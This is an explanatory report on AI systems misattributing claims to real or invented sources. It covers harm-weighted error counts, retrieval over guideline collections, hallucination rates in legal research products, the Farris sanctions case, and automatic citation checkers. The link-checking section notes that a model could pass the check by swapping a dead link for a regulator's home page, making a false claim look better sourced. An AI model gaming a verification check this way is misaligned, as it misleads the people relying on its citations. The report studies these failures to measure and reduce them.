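Counting false attributions gives a wrong page number the same weight as a tenfold overdose. This matters because minor errors can outnumber serious ones. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o produced 176 citations for reviews of mental health topics. It invented 35 of them, and 64 of the 141 real ones had errors in their details. The invented studies are more serious because they present evidence that does not exist, while an incorrect detail makes a real source harder to find.

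A better measure gives each type of error a weight:

expected harm = number of errors × chance of being believed × chance that a believer acts × severity

A model's total harm is the sum of the harm from each type of error. Belief and action need separate estimates because people trust chatbots more readily than they follow them. Trust ratings cannot be used as either probability, since an average of 7.7 out of 10 does not mean that 77% of readers believe the answer. Asking people whether they would follow a specific wrong answer, as Wadhwa and colleagues did, would be better and estimates the product of the two probabilities.

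People who know the field have to judge severity. Clinicians or lawyers could score each type of error by what would happen to someone who acted on it, without knowing which model made it. These scores depend on judgement, but so does a plain count, which treats all errors as equally bad.

Here is an example in which every number is made up for illustration. Two models each answer 1,000 questions about medicines. Severity is on a scale where the time lost to a wrong section number counts as 1:

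| Type of error | Believed | Acted on | Severity | Harm per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong section of a real guideline, correct dose | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Invented guideline, correct dose | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Real guideline, wrong dose | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 30 |

Model A makes 40 false attributions and Model B only 12, but B's errors are mostly wrong doses:

| Type of error | Model A: errors | Model A: harm | Model B: errors | Model B: harm |
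|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong section | 30 | 13.5 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Invented guideline | 8 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong dose | 2 | 60 | 8 | 240 |
| Total | 40 | 89.5 | 12 | 244.9 |

Model B makes 70% fewer false attributions but does 2.7 times as much expected harm. With the other numbers unchanged, B is still more harmful at severities below 100, as long as a wrong dose is more than about 14 times as severe as a wrong section number.

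These totals include harm that the wrong doses would have done without any institution's name. To isolate the name's effect, suppose that only 50% of readers would believe the wrong dose if the model credited it to nobody. Each wrong dose would then do 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 units of harm without the name and 30 with it, so the name adds 5. The other two types of error come with a correct dose, so all their harm comes from the false reference. The names therefore add 39.5 units of harm for Model A and 44.9 for Model B. These figures are much closer together than the totals. A hospital choosing between the models should use the totals, because its patients suffer all the harm, while a researcher studying false attribution needs the harm added by the names.

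The weights also depend on who is reading. For health workers who know the official guidance, as in Rajasthan, the name could make a wrong dose less harmful. For a patient with no medical training, it might add a little harm or none. The number of readers matters too. Li and Aral ran searches across seven countries, and Google gave an AI answer to 51% of the health queries. One false attribution there could reach far more people than the same error in a specialist tool.

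Weighting errors by harm makes small tests less reliable, because most of the expected harm comes from a few rare errors. If Model B gives a wrong dose in 8 of every 1,000 answers, the chance that a random sample of 100 answers contains none of these errors is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%, even though they account for 98% of the model's expected harm. Testers can reduce this risk by asking more of the questions where a mistake would be dangerous, such as those about children's doses, and then adjusting the totals to match how often people ask them.

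## Grounding answers in the institution's own documents

A model has less need to guess a guideline's contents when the text is in its prompt. In retrieval, software searches a set of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an open-book exam. Retrieval can still fail if the documents are out of date, the search misses the right passage or the answer doesn't match the passage.

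### Collecting the documents

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that answers from the guidelines of College A, the invented college that cut a starting dose from 10 mg in 2016 to 5 mg in 2023. The builder should download the guidelines from the source of record, not from websites that copy them. With each file, they should store the issuing body, the country, the version, the date and whether it is current, replaced or withdrawn.

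If the 2016 file stays in the collection but isn't marked as current or withdrawn, the chatbot may quote it accurately and give the outdated dose of 10 mg with a correct reference. Deleting old versions prevents this, but then the chatbot cannot say what the college recommended in 2018, which a lawyer in a negligence case may need to know. Labelling old versions is usually better, provided that someone regularly checks the college's website for changes, because a guideline the college has withdrawn will still be marked current in the hospital's copy until someone updates the label.

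Even a professionally maintained collection can include an invented document. When Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata*, he attached the fake *Varghese* ruling to his decision, watermarked to warn readers against citing it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, loaded the fake ruling's full text and added links from its citations to other fake cases. Within days, both had replaced the text with an image of the ruling. Until then, a search tool using either database could have found *Varghese* in a collection that lawyers trust.

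### Splitting and searching

One guideline may fit into a current model's prompt, but a large collection will not, so developers split the documents into passages and retrieve only a few for each question. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues published every part of a system they built on a 156-page German guideline for mouth cancer in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026). Their passages are about 400 tokens long, and each repeats the last 64 tokens of the one before, so that a short sentence that crosses a boundary appears whole in at least one passage.

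That overlap will not keep a long table together. If the column heading "severe kidney disease" ends up in one passage and the doses in the next, the model may receive a list of doses without the heading that shows which patients they are for. The builder can keep each table in one passage or repeat the column headings in every piece.

Vollmer and colleagues search the passages in two ways. One search turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which helps when the question and the guideline use different words. The other looks for shared words, which suits drug names and paragraph numbers. The system then combines the two rankings:

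score = 1/(60 + rank in first search) + 1/(60 + rank in second search)

A passage ranked first in one search and tenth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. A passage ranked third in both searches scores higher, at 2/63 = 0.0317, so the formula favours passages that both searches rank highly. A slower model then reassesses the top 20 and selects five for the prompt. In Vollmer and colleagues' test, those five contained 92% of the guideline sections needed to answer the questions.

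A passage can closely resemble the question and still not apply to it. British and American guidelines on the same drug use similar vocabulary, so the search may return the wrong country's dose. Magesh and colleagues describe the same problem in law, where the right authority depends on the court and the date as well as the wording. They asked LexisNexis's research tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned a real but obscure order by a different judge, probably because the order uses the word "judge" nine times and one of the parties is called William Luther. Filtering by country, court and status before ranking removes many such mistakes, but only if the builder recorded those details.

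### Writing the answer, or declining

The prompt should tell the model to answer only from the passages and to cite one for each claim. In the safest design, the model outputs only a passage number, and ordinary software fills in the title, date and page from the stored record, so the model can't make up those details in the reference. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a commercial service of this kind, Anthropic's Citations API, which points to the exact characters in the source.

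None of this guarantees that the passage supports the claim. The model may drop a condition, merge two recommendations or fall back on what it learned in training, and so attach a real, correctly formatted reference to a false statement. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may follow a general rule over a conflicting special rule in the retrieved text if it saw the general rule far more often in training.

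The last step is to decline to answer when no passage fits the question. A search always ranks some passage first, even if the college has never addressed the question, so the builder needs a minimum relevance score, an instruction telling the model to say when the passages don't contain the answer, or both. If the minimum is too high, the system will refuse questions it could have answered. When it declines, the system can accurately say "I found nothing on this in the documents I searched," but "College A has no guidance on this" may be a new false attribution, because the search may have missed the guidance.

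### The German guideline test

Vollmer and colleagues put 50 questions based on the mouth cancer guideline to five models, with and without retrieval. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a reference answer taken from the guideline. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged any answer that contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or that made up specifics:

| Model | Flagged answers, without retrieval | Flagged answers, with retrieval | Accuracy, without | Accuracy, with |
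|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 4.08 | 4.44 |
| GPT-5-chat | 28% | 4% | 4.18 | 4.48 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 3.40 | 4.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 3.62 | 4.34 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 3.52 | 4.38 |

Overall, the share of flagged answers fell from 42% (106 of 250) to 4% (10 of 250). The three weaker models gained most in accuracy. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant, perhaps because both were already near the top of the scale. When the researchers skipped the search and gave DeepSeek the correct section, the judge flagged none of its answers, so some of the remaining errors probably came from the search. The judge flagged wrong content whether or not the answer credited it to the guideline, so the flags measure accuracy more than false attribution.

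The reliability of the 4% figure depends on the judge. Three surgeons also rated the answers. They were not supposed to know which ones used retrieval, but when asked to guess, they were right 98.5% of the time. Vollmer and colleagues had validated the judge by its agreement with these same surgeons, so its ratings may reflect their expectations.

In an earlier round of the study, reviewers found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's unaided answers, whereas the judge later flagged 36%. They also found hallucinations more often in a GPT-5 system with the guideline (7.3%) than in three of the four models without it. That comparison mixed different models, and Vollmer and colleagues put more weight on the later experiment, which compares each model with itself. The improvement also appeared on 25 new questions, where the share of flagged answers fell from 32% to 1%, and on 20 questions about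 a second guideline, where it fell from 40% to 4%. Retrieval therefore very likely helped, but the rates depend heavily on who marks the answers.

Retrieval in this test was also about as easy as it could be, because the collection held only one document and it contained the answer to every question. The system therefore could not pick the wrong country's guideline and never had to decline to answer. The guideline was the March 2021 version, and the reference answers came from the same file, so an answer that had since gone out of date would still have been marked correct.

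### Legal research products

Commercial legal tools search far larger and messier collections. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States, and both were selling AI tools with retrieval by early 2024. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested three of these products on 202 questions registered in advance, so they could not pick questions after seeing the answers. The set included 80 general research questions, 70 about law that differed between courts or had changed, 30 about simple facts, and 22 that contained a false premise.

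The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. (Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, gives "more than 34%" for Westlaw.) All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

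Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but Lexis+ AI's complete answers were more reliable. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions, so only about a fifth of its complete answers were hallucinated. Ask Practical Law AI refused or left out the necessary sources on more than 60% of the questions, so fewer than 40% of its answers were complete, and over two fifths of those were hallucinated. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% of the questions, and 44% of its complete answers were hallucinated.

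In one of the Westlaw errors, the tool invented a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, which the US Supreme Court issues. According to this paragraph, certain deadlines are jurisdictional, meaning that a court cannot excuse a late filing. The claim about deadlines is probably also false, since the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the deadlines under a closely related provision were not jurisdictional.

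In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave an abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool linked to a different ruling that described *Casey* and had not itself been overturned, so a filter that removed overruled cases would not have removed it. The same thing can happen in medicine when a current document summarises a withdrawn guideline.

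LexisNexis could still argue that it had kept its promise, because the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question. After their test, LexisNexis released a second version of its product and said it promised "not perfection" but hallucination-free links.

Thomson Reuters (2025) also acknowledged that no AI system is entirely free from possible inaccuracies, but said its products had not generated the fake cases in a brief that had just led a California court to impose sanctions. Thomson Reuters (2026) argued that errors are built into tools that rely on text scraped from the web, because such tools cannot check whether a case is still good law. That is a sound reason to prefer a maintained collection, but the products that Magesh and colleagues tested already had one and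 still hallucinated on at least a sixth of the questions.

The company has since rebuilt CoCounsel, its legal assistant, so that every citation links to a source the lawyer can open. The law firm Steptoe welcomes the design but points out that a link does not show that the source supports the sentence that cites it.

The 17% to 33% range describes products from spring 2024, when Westlaw's tool apparently ran on GPT-4. UNC Law Library was still giving these figures in the present tense in June 2026. They are good evidence that retrieval from a trusted collection can fail, but they do not measure the same companies' current products.

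### *United States v. Farris*

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is an example of such a failure. Steven Howe was the court-appointed lawyer for John Farris, who had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing a sentence increase for leading others. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it, then repeated the process for his reply. The judges became suspicious when they noticed that the first brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

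They found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. The brief credited one to the official commentary on the federal Sentencing Guidelines and the other two to earlier Sixth Circuit rulings. It also misreported both rulings. It said *Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, when the court had upheld the increase. It said *Anthony* was decided on a lack of evidence that the defendant directed anyone, when the defendant had conceded that point and won on an unrelated one.

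Howe admitted that AI had generated the quotations and that he had not checked them properly. The court credited his candour and did not fine him. But it refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case, and sent its opinion to the circuit's chief judge to consider discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

The sources were all real, so checking that they existed would have found nothing wrong. *Farris* is weaker evidence about retrieval. UNC Law Library cites it as an example of a retrieval product hallucinating, but the opinion does not establish whether CoCounsel searched Westlaw's cases while drafting or used only the uploaded documents and the model's memory. If it did not search, the case shows that lawyers may trust a draft because of the company that supplied the tool, but it is little evidence of how well that company's search works.

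### Searching the open web

A chatbot that searches the web has no curated collection. Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consultancy PwC, tested 14 models as research agents, programs that run many searches and then write a report with citations. The 130 questions covered a wide range of topics and did not focus on institutions. For each citation, the researchers checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim. The last two checks used a judge model. These are seven of the 14:

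| Model | Link worked | Page on topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models, but support ranged from 24% to 77%. Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors, with Opus 4.6 well below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

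The support figures are probably too low. When a paragraph ended with a citation, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may have belonged to only some of them. A claim also failed if the judge's verdict was "uncertain". For the topic check, the judge received only 5,000 characters of each page. If the support check had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further into a long guideline.

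These problems are a weaker explanation for what happened when Onweller and colleagues let the agents search more. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls (searches and similar actions) to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The scores for links and topics stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. Another possibility is that longer research leads to more specific claims, which are harder to support. Either way, someone who wants to know what one institution recommends will probably do better with a few searches of its own website than with a long research report, though the experiment did not test this.

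A page can also support the claim and still be the wrong kind of source. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected 11,200 questions from 28 online communities on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance, and gave them to ten models with web search. They could open and evaluate about 761,000 of the resulting citations. A judge model classified 30.6% of these as distorting the source. It also classified each source by type, and 27.1% were of a type that experts had rated unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. Official institutions received 17.5% of the citations, while blogs and social media received 29.2%.

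Seo and colleagues' rate of distortion is lower than most of the failure rates in Onweller and colleagues' test, partly because Seo and colleagues' judge used a five-level scale and failed only the bottom two levels. Distorting a source and using an unsuitable one were close to independent across citations. Assuming independence, about 51% of the citations (0.694 × 0.729) both reflected their source and used a suitable one.

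No model did well at both using suitable sources and representing them accurately. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time, and 41.8% of its citations were to official institutions, but it distorted 42.3% of what it cited. Claude Haiku distorted only 12.3% but used unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time. For most of the models, unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common in high-stakes subjects such as medicine and finance as in other subjects. Models from the same company had similar results, which led Seo and colleagues to suspect that the company's search system influences the choice of source more than the model does.

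Readers cannot tell from an answer's conclusion whether the model relied on the institution's own documents or on someone else's account of them. When Seo and colleagues asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs. A blog's account of official advice may be correct, but the blog may also have misreported the advice before the model read it.

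Sometimes the right source is no longer online. One model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at a web address that the government had shut down months earlier. The assessment is real, but a reader who followed the dead link might have thought the model made it up. Developers who store a dated copy of each document avoid this problem.

### Why a real page ends up beside a false claim

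van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a possible explanation for citations that do not support their claims. They gave a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" Each question came once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how much this changed its tendency to begin a citation.

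Changing the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore the citation or to prevent it, even though the question was the same in both runs. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important factors. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on whether the same name appears in the document and the question, and that it may not check whether its answer came from the document. When they amplified the components involved by 20%, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers barely changed.

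If larger models work the same way, they could cite a College A page for a dose it does not contain because the page names the right drug. The experiment does not quite show this, because the unrelated documents lacked both the name and the answer. A better test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The study also used only one small model, mostly with one document at a time.

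### Legal agents

Besides searching, some agents can look up the exact wording of a law before they cite it. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agent systems on 3,414 tasks in Chinese law. Most could search statutes and cases, retrieve an article by number and check whether it applied to the facts. Even the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simple search-and-respond loop, made at least one error in 89% of its runs.

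That figure covers 27 kinds of error, including missed exceptions, wrong deadlines and contradictions between steps, so it is not a rate of false attribution. Zhou and colleagues also made the test hard on purpose, keeping a closed question only if six other models had got it wrong on all four attempts.

Zhou and colleagues' classification, which is more useful here than the total, separates invented sources from real sources that are misapplied. Citing Article 1300 of a code that has only 1,260 articles is an error of the first kind. Citing the article on a couple's joint property as the rule on their joint debts is an error of the second kind. An exact lookup should expose the first error immediately, because it will find no such article. It exposes the second only if the agent reads and understands the text it gets back. They also list errors that happen after a successful search, such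 as reading only the first of five statutes returned or taking a 2018 case to be from 2008.

On questions with a single correct answer, an average of 68% of the runs that reached it still had at least one error in their reasoning about the law or how it applied to the facts. A hospital or law firm that tests an agent only on its final answers would miss these errors, and a user might copy them into a letter or a brief.

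### What retrieval removes and what it leaves

Retrieval works very differently on the different types of false attribution:

| Type | Effect of retrieval |
|---|---|
| Invented document | Largely removed if software writes the reference from a stored record; much rarer with web search |
| Wrong institution or wrong locator | Removed from the reference in the same way, but the model can still name the wrong body in its own sentence |
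| Superseded guidance presented as current | Depends on how well someone maintains the collection |
| Invented content | Reduced, sometimes greatly, but not removed |

A system that controls only the references can still produce attributions without a reference, such as "the NHS warns". The builder therefore also has to require a source passage for every sentence that names an institution, and remove or rewrite any sentence that lacks one.

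Web search had a similar effect on GPT-5.2-thinking in HalluHard's research questions. It removed most of the bad references but hardly any of the misreporting of real sources. The remaining errors take the longest to find, because a reader has to open the source and compare it with the claim.

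## Checking references automatically

Software can compare a source with a claim much faster than a person can, but it has to find the right source first. An automatic checker usually works in six stages:

| Stage | What the checker does | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Finds each reference and splits it into title, author, date and other fields | Nothing on its own | Attributions without a reference, such as "the NHS warns" |
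| Normalise | Evens out abbreviations, capitals and punctuation | Nothing on its own, but it prevents false alarms | Nicknames, translated names and renamed institutions |
| Look up | Searches databases for the title | Invented documents | Invented titles that a database has copied from someone's reference list |
| Resolve | Follows the DOI or link | Dead links, and identifiers that belong to another document | Invented references with no identifier, or with one that works |
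| Fetch | Downloads the document | Links to pages that do not contain the document | Anything behind a paywall or a block on automated visitors |
| Compare | Tests whether the text supports the claim | Invented content and wrong locators | Guidance that has changed since the checker's copy |

Errors in the early stages carry over into the later ones. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, a checker for academic references. A parser with fixed rules read the authors correctly in 85.6% of entries, and adding a language model to reread the text raised this to 98.2%. Even so, CiteTracer wrongly flagged 6.8% of real references when it read them from a PDF and 3.3% when it received them as clean database entries.

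CiteTracer tries the fastest sources first and stops as soon as it has enough evidence that the reference is real. It checks the references it has already verified, then follows any link in the reference, then queries eight academic sources at once, and finally searches the web. It compares each field separately, so it can report that a paper exists but the reference gives the wrong year.

### How accurate the checkers are

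Independent results are much worse than developers' own. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five other checkers on 104 references that they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were real and correct, and 33 were invented or had a serious fault:

| Checker | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
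|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The test was small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. But all five checkers flagged more than a quarter of the sound references, which Badalova and Mayr attribute to errors in reading PDFs, gaps in the databases and restricted access to them.

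Hallucinator caught 88% of the faulty references here but only 24.5% in Li and colleagues' test on clean entries. The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues made most of their test cases by altering one field of a real reference, often the journal or the year, and Hallucinator mainly checks the title and author.

Some tests measure how many fake references a checker catches, but not how many real ones it wrongly flags. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tests its checker on 100 confirmed fakes from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. A program that flagged every reference would get a perfect score on that test. GPTZero's automatic checker had already flagged these fakes, so the test also left out any that such software tends to miss.

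A checker can have high accuracy and still miss many faulty references if most of the references it checks are sound. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 2,889 sound and 467 faulty references from real manuscripts. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that the CiteAudit checker was 97% accurate on artificial cases but 90% on real ones. A checker that passed every reference in the real set would have been 86% accurate.

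### Checking links and letting the model correct them

In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published a study of whether the links that models cite exist. They requested each web address and, if it failed, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive held a copy, they classed the link as stale, meaning that a real page had gone offline. Otherwise, they classed it as hallucinated.

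Researchers checked more than 23,000 links from ten models and research agents made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% had no archived copy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rate of both. For four OpenAI models with search, none of the failed links had an archived copy, which suggests that these models sometimes made up an address instead of copying one from their search results.

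Three models answering experts' questions produced a second set of 168,021 links, of which 8.2% failed. On healthcare questions, the failure rate was 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures cover links of every kind, and all the models are at least a year old.

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out links that returned an "access denied" error. But their method counts a real page as hallucinated if the archive never copied it, which pushes the rates up. This could easily happen with a regulator's PDF or a small tribunal's decision.

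They then turned the method into a tool, urlhealth, and let three models use it to correct their own links while answering 435 questions. The share of failed links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (In a separate breakdown, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links are classed as probably hallucinated. This figure may be higher because it includes links that the model later dropped.) For a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of links still failed because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had rejected.

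The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because websites blocked it or limited its visits. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links from their earlier test in an ordinary browser, 89% led to a working page or to a live site that restricted access. A checker that treats every error as a dead link will therefore reject many good sources.

The improvement is only in whether links work. A model could pass the check by replacing a dead link to an invented safety notice with a link to the regulator's home page, which would make the false attribution look better sourced. Rao and colleagues did not measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

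Software can also correct a reference's details by copying them from an official record. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the titles and author names for 931 papers and asked for full references. Of these references, 50.9% were correct in every field. After the models revised them against records that a separate program had fetched, 78.3% were fully correct. The revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been right. The method works best for documents with a persistent identifier, such as a DOI, which many institutional documents lack.

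### How close a match has to be

A database search rarely returns an exact match, so a checker needs a rule for what counts as the same document. The March 2026 audit *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* is a good example of how much depends on that rule. It took 69,557 citations from ten small and mid-sized models in four academic fields, searched three databases for each, and scored the best match out of 100:

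score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. If a citation has the right authors and year but three wrong words in a ten-word title, its title similarity is 7/13 and its score is about 72. The audit counted anything below 80 as hallucinated, so this citation would count as hallucinated even though a reader could easily find the paper.

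By that rule, the models' hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%. Lowering the cutoff to 65 reduces GPT-4o-mini's rate from 45.3% to 16.7% and the combined rate for all ten models from about 42% to 17%. The lower figures are probably closer to the share of cited papers that do not exist. A model with web search checked 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79 and classified 71 as real. Of 75 citations that scored below 65, it classified 8 as real.

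The audit's overall rates also seem to include answers in which the models chose papers from a list they had been given, which makes the models look better. When the models worked from memory, 55.0% of citations to classic papers and 74.1% of citations to recent ones failed the strict test. The control prompts told the models not to cite anything, so the lack of citations in all 3,030 control answers doesn't show what models do when nobody mentions citations. It therefore doesn't support the audit's conclusion that models invent citations only when someone asks for them.

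### Checks that need no database

A checker can also question the model that produced the reference. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of question. For the direct kind, they asked the model ten times whether a paper with a certain title exists and counted the yeses. For the indirect kind, they asked three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the paper, and then had the model compare the lists of authors. Detectives do something similar when they interview witnesses separately and ask open questions.

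When asked repeatedly who wrote a paper, GPT-4 often named different authors each time if the title was invented, but often recalled the right ones if the paper was real. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) reports that such indirect questions reduced the share of accepted references that were false by 20% to 30%. Most of the false references therefore remain, and the models in the original study are now obsolete.

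Asking a model for the author would not work for most institutional documents. A model asked three times who wrote an invented NICE guideline would probably answer "NICE" every time. Asking for the publication date, the reference number or the first recommendation would be a better test, because a model can't infer them from the institution's name.

Later work instead repeats the original request and compares the answers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, each model answered every request three times. Citations that appeared in only one of the three answers matched a database record 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard based on the same principle, in which a model abstains if two independent answers disagree.

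Agreement between different models also suggested that a reference was real. Titles that only one model gave matched a database record in 16.5% of cases, compared with 87.4% for those that two gave and 95.6% for those that three or more gave. These figures may be too favourable, because models that choose from the same list of real papers will agree on real papers. Famous papers are also easier for models to remember and more likely to be in databases. Keeping only the references that several models agree on will exclude real but obscure ones, which could include a local health authority's guidance.

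The audit also included a classifier trained to recognise hallucinated citations from their wording alone. Given one hallucinated and one verified citation from a model it had not been trained on, it would rank the hallucinated one as more suspicious about 83% of the time. A short author list was one clue that a citation was hallucinated. Institutional documents often name a single organisation as the author, so the classifier might flag many citations of real ones.

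### Why models can agree on the same invention

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

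Suppose two models are each asked for a section number, each is wrong 20% of the time, and both are wrong 12% of the time. Both are then right 72% of the time. If their wrong answers were spread evenly over 50 sections, they would agree on a wrong one in only 0.24% of cases, and nearly all matching answers would be right. If they chose the same wrong section in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, they would agree on a wrong one in 7.2% of cases, and about one matching answer in eleven (7.2/79.2) would be false.

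Models from different companies probably make similar errors partly because they learn from much of the same public text. They can pick up the same mistake or fill the same gap in the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests this as one reason why errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions.

Invented software names are a closer comparison, because a name, like a citation, is either in an official register or not. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that more than one model produced 55% of one class of invented names in the programming language Rust. *HALoGEN* (2025) found that, in one case, about 72% of the packages a model invented appeared in training text. Some were obsolete, and others had a different name in the official index. Institutional documents could cause the same kind of error, since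 a withdrawn guideline or a draft that a regulator never adopted may still appear on many websites.

Models can also invent the same reference without copying it from an existing text. A nonexistent paper, "Education Governance and Datafication", keeps appearing under the names of two real scholars, Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises an argument that such citations are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Two models that have learned the same associations may therefore produce the same combination.

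Once people cite an invented paper, web search can seem to confirm that it exists. The librarian aarontay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, discusses what appears to be the same paper, which had 43 citations on Google Scholar. The free version of ChatGPT, using search, said that the paper existed and linked to a journal page that only cited it. Some of the citing papers are dated before ChatGPT's release, so a person may have made the original error. Because each such reference is rare in training text, aarontay doubts that models learn them from it. This may be true of most invented papers, but a false reference that many websites repeat would be easier to learn.

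### Why institutional documents are harder to check

A checker for journal articles can search large indexes in which most articles have a DOI. Guidelines, safety notices and tribunal decisions often have no common identifier, and many are not in academic indexes. Li and colleagues designed CiteTracer to refer clearly non-academic sources, such as blog posts and release notes, to a person. They left these sources out of their main test because CiteTracer only has to recognise their type. A hospital therefore cannot infer from CiteTracer's 97% accuracy how well it would check a regulator's notices.

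A failed search means much less when the index is incomplete. Suppose that 5% of references are invented and that the index contains none of the inventions. If it contains 98% of real journal articles, the chance that a missing article is invented is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 72%

If the same index contains only 30% of real institutional documents, the chance that a missing one is invented is

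0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 7%

The coverage percentages are hypothetical, but the difference between them is why a failed search should lead to a better one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, followed up on 464 suspicious references by searching for each one by hand. The researchers had marked 225 of these while manually coding references, and an automatic search had failed to match the titles of the other 239. They called a reference hallucinated only if it contained details they could show to be false.

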